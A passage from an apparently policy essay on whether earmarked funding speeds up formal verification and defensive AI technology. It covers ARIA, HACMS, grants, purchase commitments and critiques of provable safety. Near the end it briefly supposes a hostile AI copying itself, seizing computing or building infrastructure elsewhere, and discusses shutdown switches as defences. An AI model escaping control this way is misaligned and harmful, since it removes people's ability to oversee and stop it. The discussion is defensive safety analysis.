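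| Unsafe AI control of a power grid | Yes | Actions outside agreed limits, if the world model is right | World models |
| AI-designed pathogens | Yes | Very little | Nobody can specify which sequences are safe |
| An AI pursuing harmful goals | Yes | Some ways of causing harm | Nobody can specify harmful behaviour in general |

In the table's second to fourth rows, saving a month or two could plausibly change the order in which capabilities arrive for individual systems. Funding for specifications and world models has the best chance of saving that time, because they are the main obstacles and few people fund work on them.

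### General AI may overtake the grant

The strongest reason to doubt that earmarked grants save time is that general AI may soon do the work anyway. Suppose a grant shortens a 24-month stage to 21.5 months, but a new general-purpose model will finish it in month 15. The grant then saves no time, however well the team spends it. This is roughly why ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant.

Other funders can also reduce the time saved by cutting their own spending. If companies respond to a $10 million grant by spending $6 million less on the same task, total funding in a $40 million field grows by only 10%, and the time saved falls from 2.5 months to 1.1.

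Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, discuss both problems and don't think either is decisive. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and a lead that soon disappears can still be valuable if it falls at a crucial time. They advise funders to choose work that companies have little reason to pay for, or that AI will automate slowly because it depends on people or on biological experiments. They also prefer good datasets to tools built around one generation of models, because the next generation may make such tools useless.

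Forethought expects earmarked funding to bring forward fashionable or obviously profitable applications by only weeks or a few months, but those that are hard to envision or held back by other obstacles by many months or even years. Finding proofs is now clearly in the first group. Agreeing on a specification for a water plant is probably in the second, though AI could make the drafting much faster.

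In 2024, Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe AI, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. In a comment on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he wrote that this would "open the floodgates" for safety and other applications. AI has since gone well beyond that level, but few verified products have appeared so far. Better proof-finding evidently wasn't enough by itself, though some of the delay may be the time people need to build things with models that only recently became this good.

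Forethought lists four ways to bring an application forward, and they suggest where money could still help:

- Supply training data and ways to grade results. A collection of specifications with known mistakes, for example, could train AI reviewers to notice that "same elements" is missing.
- Build software around existing models so that they perform a particular task better. General models are likely to overtake much of this.
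- Persuade laboratories and governments to reserve computing for the application. This will matter more as AI does more of the research.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as awkward interfaces, lack of trust or weak demand.

The last of these suits formal verification best, since a hospital won't replace its infusion pumps just because a better prover exists. A funder can also begin it without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires broad agreement, because if one company stops, another can carry on.

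Early funding can also have a lasting effect. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that AI progress is path-dependent, so the capabilities that come first influence what people build next. For example, Sloan's grant of about $2 million in 2023 helped to establish Lean, which AI companies now use to train and test their provers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see the best opportunities in promising early-stage approaches, before richer organizations commit to a rival. That counts in favour of the Sloan grant and somewhat against ARIA's toolkit, which has to compete with Lean now that the large companies have adopted it.

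### Demonstrations and promises to buy

A public demonstration can achieve more than its own budget pays for if it persuades other people to spend. Ammann calls this "discursive impact". She argues that working systems with guarantees would change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies think is achievable, and so what they attempt. She expects the effect to build slowly but last.

HACMS has been slow to influence later funders and buyers. ARIA's programme, which followed its example, began seven years after HACMS ended, and military contracts still don't generally require proofs. If ARIA's cybersecurity teams take as long to influence buyers, most of the effect will come in the 2030s. It could come sooner because the cybersecurity threat is more pressing now, and because an ordinary company can see more clearly how a verified login server would help it than how a verified helicopter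 would.

Defensive acceleration (def/acc) is the idea of advancing technologies that favour defenders. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange divides it into three tasks: choosing the areas that matter most, developing defensive technologies there first, and carrying out a plan, made in advance, to get them to defenders. Moulange argues that funders should not leave the third task to chance. Most of the earmarked money goes to the second, though DARPA's Capstone projects are an exception.

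One way to plan for the third is to promise to buy the result. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government agrees beforehand to pay for AI with certain capabilities. This could also work for a proof. In the power station example from the discussion of venture funding, verification cost $2 million but was worth only $1 million to the owner. If a government promised slightly over $1 million for a verified control system, the verification would be worth buying for the owner.

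The promise would also work well with rapid AI progress. If better models cut the cost of the proof to $500,000, the supplier could deliver sooner, although the government would then be paying more than it needed to. The same progress could make a fixed grant to develop a prover worthless. The main difficulty is that payment can't depend on a machine-checked proof alone, because a supplier could collect the money for proving a specification that excludes nothing important. Independent, paid reviewers would have to approve the specification first.

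### When the same money helps attackers

Even a grant that speeds up verification may not change which capabilities arrive first, because the same work can make AI better at reasoning in general. Dalrymple nevertheless offered ARIA's tools to the frontier laboratories as training tasks, and called the arrangement "a win-win" in an interview with ARIA.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already described how such training could generate its own data. One model translates statements from ordinary language into formal ones, and another tries to prove them. When the second model finds a proof, the proof becomes training data for it. If the proved statement also turns out to be useful in the way the original was, the translation becomes training data for the first model. Both models improve and can then handle harder material. People could use them to verify a program or to look for weaknesses in it.

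Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest weighing the benefit of having the application earlier against the downside of having powerful AI in general earlier. For something like an automated negotiation tool, the downside is probably negligible because the tool contributes little to AI research. Formal reasoning is much more central to AI research, so the downside could be considerable.

If $10 million is too little to speed up general AI noticeably, it can't help attackers much through general AI either. Suppose an attack capability and the defence against it are both 24 months away, and a grant adds 25% to spending on the defence but only 1% to spending on the general research that attackers benefit from. The defence arrives 2.5 months sooner and the attack 0.12 months sooner, so the defence gains about 2.4 months on the attack. It is inconsistent to argue both that earmarked money is too small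 to matter and that it will greatly accelerate AI.

An unusually effective tool would be an exception, because free software can influence far more spending than it cost to make. If every laboratory trained on ARIA's examples, and this made attackers' progress 12% faster, the attack would also arrive 2.5 months sooner and the defence would gain nothing. An effect that large from one set of examples seems unlikely, since laboratories already have plenty of proofs and programs to train on. Lean as a whole could more plausibly have such an effect, but laboratories already have it, so refusing to fund it now would not take it away.

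Faster progress on both sides could even favour defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* presents a model in which large organizations, which it treats as the defenders, get new technology T years before small groups that might misuse it. If technology improves by a share g each year, the defenders' technology is ahead by a factor of (1 + g)ᵀ:

- With a two-year lead and growth of 20% a year, the factor is 1.2², or 1.44.
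- With the same lead and growth of 40%, it is 1.4², or 1.96.

So faster growth increases the defenders' advantage if the lead stays the same length. AI may shorten the lead by giving small groups some of the newer technology at once. If these groups get half the difference, the two factors fall to about 1.18 and 1.32. If they get all of it, both factors fall to 1 and faster growth no longer helps the defenders.

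Cybersecurity is closer to the unfavourable end of this range. Anyone can download a capable open AI model or rent a better one, and defenders take time to install fixes even when they are ready. The theoretical model also assumes that large organizations use new technology for defence as soon as they have it, but the reported flaws that remain unfixed in Anthropic's ledger contradict this. Funding that gets defences installed faster is therefore safer than funding that makes everyone's AI models more capable.

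### Dangers that proofs may not address

Some critics accept that verified software is useful but doubt that it has much to do with the main risks from AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers would make the proof easier but irrelevant, because computers round them and the rounding can cause errors.

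Dalrymple and colleagues' framework avoids some of this by checking an AI's effects against a world model. The speaker replies that this only moves the difficulty, since someone must now show that the world model matches reality, and would prefer that people worked out directly what could go wrong. One of the talk's examples is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is a joke or a guess, but nobody has a specification of "safe for humans" that a proof could use.

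*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology in general lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that engineers can rarely measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. Omohundro answered that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that known physical laws cover everyday conditions and that engineering fields already have usable models based on those laws.

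His reply is more convincing for machines that people design from scratch, such as a pump controller, than for a living cell, which nobody designed to be easy to verify. Another commenter noted that even with the right physical laws, scientists mostly rely on approximations found by experiment, which hold only in particular circumstances.

Another objection is that, even for pure software, a programmer can prove that a program resists attack, but it is much harder to prove that the program won't harm something else. The commenter who raised this imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary-looking requests to an old database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

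This explains why ARIA's move to cybersecurity made its task more achievable. "Only authorised devices can connect" is a statement about the software being protected, while "this AI will do no harm" is about everything the AI might affect. Omohundro said he was focusing on protecting infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, from AI attacks so that people could keep control of how much computing power an AI has and whether it can copy itself. A commenter called this a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure elsewhere. That would be harder than breaking into existing computers, so the protection could still delay such an AI.

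*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* sets the most demanding standard. It considers a world where many people have powerful AI and governments regulate it lightly. Defensive technology would then have to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic, and the paper expresses doubt that it would. If there were five such areas and defences had an independent 80% chance of succeeding in each, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Raising the chance in cybersecurity alone to 90% would increase the overall chance to only 37%.

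On this view, funding verified software can't be the whole plan. But the same calculation gives a reason to do it, since cutting the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points would be worth far more than ARIA's entire budget. The paper also accepts that defensive technology may avoid some risks. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of cheap tests and more ambitious proofs, because nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger. Their nearer-term examples include secure software, verified sensors and switches that can shut an AI down remotely. Each would be useful even if nobody ever verified a powerful AI as a whole.
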